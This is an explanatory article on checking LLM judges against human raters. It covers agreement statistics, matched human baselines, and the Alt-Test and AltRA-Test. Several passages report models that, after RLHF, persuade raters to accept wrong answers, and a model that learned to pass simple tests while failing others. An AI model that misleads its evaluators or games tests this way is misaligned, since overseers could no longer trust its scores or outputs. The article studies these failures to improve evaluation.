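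GPT-5's scores had a correlation with the raters' of 0.483 on work done with Claude models and 0.179 on work done with GPT models. GPT-5 also scored the GPT work 0.33 points higher than the raters did, and the Claude work 0.15 points higher. A judge that favours its own family would produce differences like these, but the check is too small to establish favouritism or rule it out. The correlations rest on only about 27 cases per family, and the difference between them is well within chance. The difference between the 0.33 and 0.15 points is borderline (p = 0.07).

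Keeping raters blind to the model's name guards against this, though less well when they can recognize a model from its writing.

### Mistakes that raters can't see

Many chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also makes the models' mistakes harder to spot. Raters judged answers from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after seeing a model's argument for one of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

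| Task | Wrong answers that raters accepted | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | up 18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed, but the raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points. Comparing the two versions by human approval would therefore have shown an improvement that was mostly not real. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

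In the programming task, raters strongly tended to share such errors. Two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, but a rater's verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with the truth. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they could all accept a program that failed only on harder inputs.

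These raters had little time, and the models were small. The programming result also follows partly from the study's design, because the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate what raters do. The second row is closer to normal practice, since developers train models on votes like those from Chatbot Arena.

### Raters who let a chatbot do the work

A crowd worker can paste an item into a chatbot and submit its verdict. Many workers may use the same few chatbots, so their labels will contain the same errors. This is especially harmful when the labels are used to check an LLM judge. Suppose a judge agrees with honest raters 80% of the time and with a similar chatbot 95% of the time. If 40% of the "human" labels come from the chatbot, the judge's measured agreement with humans will be 86% rather than 80%.

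Nobody knows how common LLM use is among crowd workers in rating tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those, 44 had noticed LLM use, most often from the writing style or very fast completion. LLM use is harder to detect in ratings because they have no writing style.

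Researchers also disagree about the danger from AI programs that fill in surveys with no person involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of quality checks. Prolific then funded a study that put likely AI answers at under 1% on 12 survey platforms and about 16% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders can't test its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, replied that he had overstated the danger. Both sides may be right, since Westwood tested whether a program could pass the checks, while Prolific's study estimated how common AI answers are. Neither measured how many people ask a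 chatbot for their ratings.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect ratings copied from a chatbot without knowing the right answers. The researcher first gets a chatbot's label for each item, then groups the items by that label. Within each group, the method measures how often a worker and a colleague give the same item the same label, then subtracts how often the worker's label for one item matches the colleague's label for a different item. For example, two honest workers might agree on 80% of the comments that the chatbot called toxic, while their labels for different comments in that group match 60% of the time, which gives a score of 0.2. A worker who copies the chatbot labels every comment in the group toxic, so the two rates are equal and the score is 0.

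Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with simulated cheats. It works best when the researcher uses the same chatbot as the workers. It can miss people who form their own opinion first and then blend it with the chatbot's. Honest workers will also score near zero on easy items where everyone, including the chatbot, gives the same label.

### The objection that the judge knows better

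A strong LLM judge may now make fewer mistakes than the people who check it. If so, a disagreement between them no longer shows that the judge was wrong.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from competition-style maths problems with known answers. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged whether a model's answers were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the final answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Three small commercial models did the same task and, when they could reason before deciding, were correct 85.0% and 90.8% of the time, respectively. The study used only 40 problems and its human raters were not professional mathematicians, but the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than the three it tested.

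When both groups saw the reasoning, kappa between the models and the students was 0.49. Many readers would take that as a sign of a mediocre judge, but a judge more accurate than the students can produce the same kappa. If a model is right 90.8% of the time, the students are right 80.9% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 25% of items and have a kappa of about 0.50. The model will be right in about 70% of those disagreements. A perfect judge would agree with these students only 81% of the time, while a judge that copied all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time.

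Treating such raters' verdicts as the truth can make an accurate score worse. Suppose a perfect judge reports that a model's pass rate is 60%. The raters accept 90% of the good answers and, like the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, 65% of the bad ones. They therefore pass 80% of all answers, so an analyst who adjusts the judge's score to match theirs adds 20 percentage points of error.

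The objection applies only to questions with a right answer. If the question is whether people find a joke funny, the score should measure their reactions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes how a judge can also look better than people only because of the way researchers pool disputed ratings. And a judge that beats students at maths may still be too lenient towards one model. But the objection is sound for factual questions, and answering it requires evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' unaided opinion.

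### Ways to find out who is right

One solution is to give raters a verified reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They didn't need legal training, and their kappa was 0.88. They accepted 72.0% of the answers, while the LLM judge accepted 62.1%. In nearly all the disagreements, they accepted an answer that the judge rejected, sometimes because a correct answer lacked detail. Grades based on a reference are much better evidence of judge error than two laypeople's opinions of the law would be. The method still depends on the official answer being correct and on raters recognizing a good answer with different wording. The reference also doesn't settle how much detail an answer needs.

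When a program can check an answer, the result doesn't depend on persuading a human rater. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' study came with an average of 34 tests each, which caught faults that the students' two or three tests missed. But a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. When the researchers trained a model to pass two simple tests, it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed others. Proof-checking software can confirm every step of a formal proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Most essays and chat replies have no such automatic check.

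Experts can also adjudicate items on which the raters and the judge disagree. This assumes that the experts can tell who is right and that they form their own view. In SummEval, the experts scored the summaries a second time after seeing one another's scores, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. They may have corrected mistakes or moved towards their colleagues' scores, and alpha would rise either way. To keep their view independent, adjudicators should not know which verdict came from the judge.

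Reviewing only the disagreements also biases the results in the judge's favor, because its agreement rate rises whenever the expert sides with it and can never fall. The expert also never sees the errors that the judge and the raters share, so the expert should review a random sample of the agreements too. For example, if the judge and the raters agree on 880 of 1,000 items and the expert overturns 5 in a sample of 100 of those, about 44 of the 880 agreed labels are wrong.

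Using a second judge to choose items for review has the same gap. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, disagreement between two LLM judges helped predict which answers people would also find hard to score. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, which a check for disagreement would miss. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that human raters had rejected.

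Finally, raters can get help from AI, but the available experiments give little reason to let the model that wrote an answer provide it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, students were no more accurate when they read the model's reasoning (80.9%, against 83.6% without it), and the small drop could be chance. Wen and colleagues' raters did worse when RLHF had made the model's arguments more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found a related effect in LLM judges, using wrong answers to school maths problems that the judges had accepted before seeing any reasoning. After seeing the reasoning, the judges caught 72% of these answers when the model had not yet gone through preference training, and 60% when it had.

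Information from outside the answer is more promising. For maths problems, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the reasoning to point out inconsistencies with the model's other attempts at the same problem. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check. Both changes helped LLM judges tell right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers did not test them on people. AI assistance also depends on the assistant making different mistakes from the judge. If they are the same model, or two models that share many errors, the assistant can lead raters into the judge's mistakes, and the raters' agreement with the judge will then look like confirmation that the judge is right.

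## Measuring whether the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other

Raters disagree and make mistakes, so even a perfect judge would not match them every time. An agreement of 0.6 between a judge and raters is poor if the raters agree with one another at 0.8, and very good if they agree at 0.4. Researchers therefore compare the two figures. But either figure can mislead by itself, and the usual way of comparing them favours the judge.

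### Why a single figure can mislead

Percent agreement looks high whenever most answers pass. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested thirteen judges on nine models' answers to trivia questions. Nearly all the judges had high percent agreement with human raters, but they differed clearly on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure much like kappa. Llama-3 8B agreed with raters on well over 80% of the answers, yet its pi was only 0.59. Even judges with a pi above 0.8 gave some models scores up to five percentage points away from the human score.

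Chance-corrected measures such as kappa can make agreement look worse than it is. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write legal assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students checked whether each assessment contained the four steps that the court follows. They gave the same answer 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. Almost every step was present, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. Because so few steps were missing, neither figure is much evidence of how well the students could spot a missing one.

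Correlation doesn't show whether a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. Such a judge could rank answers well, but its average score would be about 0.3 too low. When Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the raters' mean score, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

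### Single answers and averages per model

A judge can be unreliable on single replies and still be fairly good at comparing models, because averaging over many replies reduces random error. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and a panel of three LLM judges rate 300 replies from 25 models on five traits, such as guardedness and verbosity. The correlation between people's and judges' ratings ranged from 0.14 (deference) to 0.60 (guardedness) on single replies, and from 0.38 to 0.78 on the averages for each model.

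Some of the judges' weak agreement with people on single replies came from unreliable human ratings. Most replies had about three ratings, and the reliability of their mean was only 0.43 for guardedness and 0.20 for deference. Even a perfect judge could expect a correlation no higher than the square root of that reliability, which is 0.66 for guardedness and 0.45 for deference. The judges' 0.60 on guardedness is therefore close to the maximum, while their 0.14 on deference is far below it. The sampling also raised the judges' correlations a little, because Contreras chose replies to cover the full range of judge scores, and a wider range raises a correlation.

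Averaging does not remove an error that the judge makes on every answer from a particular model. On verbosity, the judges' averages per model correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the replies, compared with 0.44 for people's averages. The judges seem to have rated mostly length, while people also reacted to something else, perhaps needless disclaimers. The judges' averages still correlated with people's at 0.53, which many readers would accept as reasonable agreement. With only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.82.

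Model rankings are an even easier test. Thakur and colleagues tried a simple program that marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer. Its pi was only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.99. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so a crude method could put them in nearly the right order. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, cite a study of chatbots in which automatic measures ranked the systems perfectly while their agreement with people on single items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. They recommend reporting agreement on both systems and single items, and warn that a judge that ranks older systems correctly may fail on new ones that work differently.

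The right level at which to measure agreement depends on how people will use the scores. If they want to find bad replies and repair them, the judge must be right about single replies. A published ranking needs accurate averages for each model, but a rank correlation across a few very different models is poor evidence that the judge can separate two close ones.

### Judges that agree with one another

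Some researchers run several judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of quality. Raina and colleagues tested this on the human-rights cases. The law students and three judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) used the court's reasoning as the reference and scored, from 1 to 5, how comprehensively each assessment covered each legal step. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Correlations between each judge's scores and the students' mean scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues concluded that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

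Agreement among the judges was no evidence that they agreed with people, but the study is weaker evidence that the judges did worse than a person would have. The students gave scores within one point of each other 87% of the time. Most of their scores were 4 or 5, so small differences of opinion were enough to push alpha close to zero. If any two students' scores correlate at about 0.09, a fourth student's scores would correlate at only about 0.14 with the mean of the first three. All three judges did at least that well. The 0.14 is a rough estimate, because alpha also falls when one student is stricter than another. Still, the students' scores are too noisy to show whether the judges or the students assessed the reasoning better.

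The judges also disagreed with each other on conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08, about the same as the students' 0.11. Claude Opus 4.7 gave scores about half a point below the students', and DeepSeek V4 Pro about half a point above. Yet the average scores again agreed, with the judges and the students all ranking the three prompts that the researchers had given GPT-5.4 in the same order.

Contreras found another case where models agreed with each other but not with people. He asked the 25 models to describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04) and concerns one of five traits, so it is suggestive at best.

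### Building a fair human baseline

The most detailed method for comparing a judge with people comes from *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. Its researchers reanalysed three datasets from software engineering, each with several human ratings per item and scores from the judge that had done best in the original study:

- **Code summaries.** Three raters scored each of 1,163 short descriptions of Java or Python code. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
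- **Commit messages.** Six raters scored 400 notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. The judge was GPT-4.
- **Code readability.** Nine students scored 124 pieces of Java code. The judge was Mistral Large.

Most studies compare the raters' agreement with one another to the judge's agreement with the pooled label, here the median rating. The researchers call the difference the raw gap:

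raw gap = α(raters with one another) − α(judge with the median of all raters)

A positive gap means that people agree with each other better than the judge agrees with them. A negative gap doesn't necessarily mean the reverse, because the formula compares the judge with a pooled label, in which the raters' random errors partly cancel, but compares each rater with other individual raters, whose errors remain in full.

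A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each rating is the item's true quality plus independent noise, and any two raters' scores have a correlation of r. The correlation between one rater's scores and the mean of k other raters is then:

r / √(r + (1 − r) / k)

If the correlation between any two raters, r, is 0.50, a judge exactly as good as a sixth rater would have a correlation of 0.65 with the pooled label of the other five. It would seem to beat people, because their correlation with each other is only 0.50. A worse judge, with a correlation of only 0.39 with each individual rater, would reach 0.50 against the pooled label and seem to be as good as a person.

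The matched gap fixes this by giving people the same advantage:

matched gap = α(each rater with the median of the other raters) − α(judge with the median of all raters)

Suppose three raters give a summary 2, 4 and 5. The judge's score is compared with their median, 4, and each rater's score is compared with the median of the other two. The first rater's 2 is compared with 4.5, the second's 4 with 3.5, and the third's 5 with 3. Doing this for each rater on all 594 Java summaries gives 1,782 pairs of scores, and the alpha of those pairs is the matched human baseline. It's important to leave out the rater's own score. Thakur and colleagues compared each rater with a majority that included that rater's vote, which overstates how well people agree.

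The judge still has a small advantage because it is compared with the median of all the raters, which is slightly more stable than the median of all but one used for each human rater.

The third comparison does without pooled labels and treats the judge as an extra rater:

pairwise gap = average α(rater with rater) − average α(judge with rater)

The results below cover one criterion from each dataset. These are content adequacy for code summaries, meaning how well a summary covers what the code does, and how well a commit message explains the reason for the change.

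| | Java summaries | Commit messages | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with one another | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Judge with pooled label | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Matched human baseline | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Average rater with rater | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Average judge with rater | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

On commit messages and readability, the judge is ahead of people in the raw comparison but behind in both fairer ones. On the Java summaries, it is far behind by every measure. From the raters' agreement with one another, the simple noise model predicts matched baselines of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40, close to the measured 0.84, 0.78 and 0.40. Comparing the judge with a pooled label gives it a small advantage when raters agree well, as on the Java summaries, and a large one when there are many noisy raters, as on readability.

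The evidence that the judges fall short is stronger for some tasks than for others. The pairwise gap is 0.25 on the Java summaries, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.30. It is 0.04 on commit messages, which is still distinguishable from zero. On readability the gap is 0.07, but the interval includes zero.

Han and colleagues also treated each judge as an extra rater. Their three experts had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and four judges agreed with the experts slightly better, at 0.804 to 0.813. This can happen without any flaw in the comparison, because errors by either expert lower the agreement between two experts, while only the expert's errors lower agreement with a judge that has no random error. The test is fragile because it accepts a judge whose kappa is at most one standard deviation below the experts' average, and that standard deviation comes from only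 three pairs of experts. Between 18 and 33 of the 54 judges pass, depending on the cut-off.

### Why judges seem to beat people on disputed items

Overall figures mix clear items with disputed ones, so *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also splits each dataset by how much the raters disagreed. On the 23 Java summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 with the median, compared with 0.02 for the matched human baseline. The judge had the same 0.43 lead on 68 disputed Python summaries.

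The way the analyst selected the items can produce this appearance of superhuman judgement on hard cases. Suppose an analyst picks only summaries that one rater scored 2 and another scored 4, because of that disagreement. A third person, whose scores played no part in the selection, will often give scores at or near 3, midway between the other two. That person will seem to understand the items better than either rater, even if all three are equally skilled.

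The researchers tested this by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one of the three raters, called an item disputed if the other two disagreed, and compared the held-out rater with those two. The held-out rater led by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way on the same items, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. A judge's lead over people on disputed items is therefore no evidence that it is better than people.

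Having six raters for the commit messages makes a cleaner test possible. On the 200 most disputed messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label for how well the message explained the reason, while the raters had 0.40 with one another. Against the matched baseline of 0.57, GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers used three raters to determine which messages counted as disputed and only the other three to measure agreement, the lead fell to 0.03.

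Selecting undisputed items also distorts the comparison, this time in people's favour. If only items on which all raters agree are kept, human agreement is 1.00 by definition, and no judge can match it. GPT-4-turbo's agreement of 0.63 on content adequacy for unanimous Java summaries therefore looks worse than it should. When the researchers selected undisputed commit messages based on the other raters' scores, a held-out rater's agreement was 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining the reason. GPT-4 was still significantly behind on both. On readability, the same correction roughly halved the judge's shortfall, from 0.27 to 0.13, and the gap was no longer significant.

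### Do newer models agree better?

The original judges were old models by 2026, so the researchers repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The newer models were not consistently better. For content adequacy on the Java summaries, they scored 0.59, 0.49 and 0.52 respectively, while GPT-4-turbo scored 0.58 and the matched human scored 0.84. They were better than GPT-4 at rating how well a commit message describes a change, but worse at rating how well it explains the reason. On readability, they scored between 0.17 and 0.19, while the older Mistral Large scored 0.28. Each newer model beat the older judge in at most four of nine comparisons.

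Judges may still be improving despite these results. The researchers reused prompts written for the older models, and different prompts might have suited the newer ones better. A newer model may also apply a stricter standard than the raters, which lowers alpha even if the model ranks the items well. A model that notices faults the raters missed will also agree with those raters less, as in the earlier example of the maths students.

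Two methods that combine several judgements from GPT-5.4-mini did better on readability. CodeVisionary, in which several agents score an item and then negotiate, reached 0.52, and SE-Jury, which merges the verdicts of several judging strategies, reached 0.46. Neither score differed significantly from the human baseline of 0.40. CodeVisionary also matched people on conciseness, but its agreement on the fluency of summaries was only 0.02 for Java and 0.09 for Python, so a judge needs to be checked separately on each criterion.

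### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Tables split by level of disagreement are hard to use for ranking many judges. For this purpose the researchers propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It is meant to be 0 for random scoring and 1 for agreement at the human level. It uses three distances for each item i:

- Hᵢ is the average distance between two raters' scores.
- Jᵢ is the average distance between the judge's score and the raters' scores.
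- Rᵢ is the average distance between the raters' scores and those of a random scorer, which ignores the item but uses each score as often as the raters do overall.

Each item has a weight wᵢ = Rᵢ − Hᵢ, or zero if that is negative. The score is then:

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Jᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

The numerator measures how much closer the judge is to the raters than random scoring would be, and the denominator measures the same for the raters themselves. The researchers illustrate it with three items on a scale from 1 to 5, where all five scores are equally common overall:

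| Raters' scores | Judge's score | H | R | Weight | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | any | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | – |

The raters differ more on the last item than random scores would, so the calculation leaves that item out. The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60, which puts it 60% of the way from random scoring to the raters' level.

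By this measure, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.57 when judging the content adequacy of Java summaries, and GPT-4 scored 0.87 when judging how well commit messages explain the reason for a change. All three newer models scored below zero on the conciseness of Java summaries, which means they were further from the raters than a random scorer would be. The score avoids arbitrary cut-offs between clear and disputed items, but it depends mostly on the clear ones. In the Java content ratings, the 51% of summaries with unanimous scores carry 88% of the weight.

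These weights bring back the selection problem, because the formula gives most weight to items on which the raters happened to agree and then measures human agreement on those same items. A new rater of equal skill would therefore score below 1. Suppose half of all answers are good and each rater correctly marks an answer as pass or fail 90% of the time, independently of the others. With three raters, only unanimous items have any weight. A fourth rater of equal skill would disagree with the unanimous verdict about 10% of the time and get an HCA of 0.80. With six existing raters, a new one would get 0.86. GPT-4's 0.87 on commit messages may thus be about what another person would get, which fits its small matched gap of 0.03. It would be better to compare a judge's HCA with a held-out rater's than with 1.

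The score also becomes unstable when raters barely agree. On readability, several judges score above 1, but the raters' agreement is so close to random that the judges' ranking means little. The researchers separately report the gap between human and random agreement so that readers can see when this happens.

### When the judge and the raters come close

In *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the judge agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a reply breaks a given rule. Each of three pairs of raters labelled 30 replies, 90 in total. The judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, while the two raters in a pair agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa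 of 0.76. The judge was compared with individual raters rather than with their pooled labels, so pooling gave it no advantage.

The study's 90 replies make it unlikely that the judge is very bad overall, but they are too few to establish that it is as good as a person. Because the labels are yes or no, the counts can be worked out from the percentages. The raters in a pair disagreed on 10 replies, where the judge necessarily agreed with one of them. On the other 80, it contradicted both raters seven times. These counts give the gap of 0.05 in kappa a margin of error of about 0.15, so the judge could agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other, or its kappa could be 0.20 lower. Results for individual raters, each based on only 30 replies, also vary widely, from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.86.

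Huang and colleagues ran a second check with 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge's kappa was 0.65, compared with 0.73 between raters. This gap is also within the margin of error, but the results for individual rules were concerning. On flattery, the raters agreed with each other 90% of the time (kappa 0.76), while the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time (kappa 0.44). It contradicted both raters on 5 of the 18 replies where they agreed. Twenty replies are too few for a precise estimate, but two other judges did no better on this rule. Flattery is also among the rules that chatbots broke most often according to the judge, so errors there have a real effect on the benchmark's results.

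The ranking of models was much more stable than the individual verdicts. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of only 0.44 with the raters in the second check, yet it ranked the 26 models almost exactly as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The ranking therefore depends little on which of the two judges is used, but people might still rank the models differently.

### What to report

A report on a judge should give the judge's agreement with people next to a human baseline measured on the same items with the same formula. It should also give the number of items and raters, and a confidence interval for the difference between the two. For example, on 594 Java summaries with three raters each, the judge had an alpha of 0.58 with the pooled label for content adequacy, while a held-out rater had 0.84. Studies with only two raters per item can compare the judge with each rater separately, as Huang and colleagues did.

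The report should also give the share of items that passed and the average scores from the judge and from people, so readers can tell whether percentage agreement is high only because the items were easy, and whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. If the judge's scores will be used to compare models, the report should give agreement on single items as well as on averages per model, and say how many models those averages cover. All these figures should be given separately for each criterion.

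*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also recommends splitting the results by how much the raters disagreed, with a check for selection effects. Any claim that a judge can replace people should be limited to the tasks and criteria on which it proved reliable, and disputed items should still go to human reviewers. Researchers should also publish every rater's individual scores. The matched baselines above could be calculated only because the original studies published these scores, since pooled labels alone don't show how well one person agrees with the rest.

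## Testing whether a judge may replace human raters

A matched human baseline shows how far a judge falls short of a person, but researchers still have to decide whether the gap is small enough for the judge to replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that accuracy, kappa and correlation have no agreed passing threshold, and that a sensible one would differ between tasks.

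A non-inferiority test checks that the judge isn't worse than people by more than an acceptable amount. The researcher sets this amount, called the margin, and starts from the assumption that the judge is worse by at least that much. The judge passes only if the data make this assumption implausible. At the usual 5% level, a judge that is worse by more than the margin will pass at most one time in twenty. Finding no significant difference between the judge and people isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss even a large difference.

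In the benchmark on unhealthy attachment to chatbots, the judge's kappa was 0.05 below the raters', plus or minus 0.15. If the researchers had set a margin of 0.10, the judge would have failed, because its true shortfall could be as large as 0.20.

Researchers should give a reason for the margin. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* allowed models to be two percentage points less accurate than people at classifying uses of "they", on the grounds that a smaller loss would hardly matter in practice, while a larger one could affect later linguistic analysis.

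### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror's Alt-Test needs at least three raters, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The researcher holds out one rater at a time and measures how close that rater and the judge each come to the remaining raters on each item. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the distance from the remaining raters' scores.

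Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the held-out rater, and ρ_rater the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that rater if a significance test supports the claim that

ρ_judge > ρ_rater − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

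Suppose three students and a judge label 100 items, and ε is 0.15:

| Held-out rater | Judge closer | Rater closer | Tied | ρ_judge | ρ_rater | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 73 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
| B | 14 | 13 | 73 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.001 |
| C | 8 | 22 | 70 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The judge beats A and B, two of the three raters, so it passes. It beats A even though A was closer to the others more often, because a deficit of 0.03 is well within the allowance ε. If ε were 0.10, the p-values for A and B would rise to 0.09 and 0.019. Neither is low enough after the correction, so the judge would beat none of the raters. Researchers therefore need to choose ε before they see the results.

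Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters such as students and 0.2 for experts, since replacing an expert saves the most. This gives the judge the most leeway on expert tasks, where mistakes may also do the most harm. They accept that the harm from mistakes can be a reason to choose a different value, so a medical project could justify a stricter one.

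A judge can pass the test because of its results on very few items. For *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students compared descriptions of neurons in a language model on 50 items, with ε set to 0.15. The judge beat all three, with an average ρ of 0.897 against 0.885 for the students. These figures imply that the judge and the held-out student tied on 78% of items, so each comparison depended on the remaining 11 or so.

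Ties cause more trouble when nearly all items have the same label. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, 89% of the experts' consistency ratings were 5, the top score. A judge that always answered 5 would pass the Alt-Test on consistency. Mistral 7B passed on consistency because it gave mostly 5s, while the stronger models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Across all four criteria, Mistral 7B's scores had only a 0.12 correlation with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving less weight to items with common labels.

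The study covered six models and ten datasets. With a plain prompt, none of the models passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark on which GPT-4 had seemed to match people in 2023. This doesn't prove that the models were worse than people, because MT-Bench items had only about two ratings each, so a held-out rater could usually be compared with just one other person. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

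The result of an Alt-Test also depends on which items it includes. In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students could discard any item they felt unable to judge, and the researchers left those items out of the test. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge handles the hardest items.

The Alt-Test also needs each rater to label many items, which is often impossible with crowd workers. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate ten pairs each, far too few to test the judge against any one of them. It used the average of ρ_judge instead, which describes the judge's performance but does not control the risk of accepting a bad judge.

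### AltRA-Test

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement by comparing panels of ratings instead of individual raters. Every item needs at least three human ratings, but it doesn't matter who gave them. The procedure is:

1. Draw items at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. Draw three human ratings for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels. Call it R_h.
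3. Replace one randomly chosen rating in each panel with the judge's rating, and calculate alpha again. Call it R_m.
4. Calculate the change in agreement plus the margin.
5. Repeat these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the result of step 4 is above zero in more than 95% of the repeats.

The quantity in step 4 is

(R_m − R_h) + c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here k is the number of ratings in a panel, and k_c is the panel size for which the researchers chose c. With panels of three, k_c / k is 1, so the default c of 0.1 lets the judge increase the raters' disagreement, 1 − R_h, by up to 10%. If the raters' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panels' alpha must be reliably above 0.56.

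That sounds strict, but the judge supplies only one rating in three, which dilutes its errors. Omar and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. If the judge and the raters use each label equally often, it amounts to

R_m − R_h = (2 / k) × (judge's alpha with individual raters − raters' alpha with one another)

With panels of three and c at 0.1, the judge's alpha with individual raters can therefore be lower than theirs with one another by up to 0.15 × (1 − R_h). The software-engineering data from the previous section give a rough idea of what this means:

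| | Rater with rater | Judge with rater | Gap | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Commit messages | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Readability | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The judge clearly fails on the Java summaries. On commit messages, its gap is just inside the limit, but it would probably fail there too, because 400 messages are too few to show that the true gap is below 0.05. On readability, the raters hardly agree with one another, so the margin is wide. The judge is well inside the limit even though it agrees with the raters less than two-thirds as well as they agree with one another.

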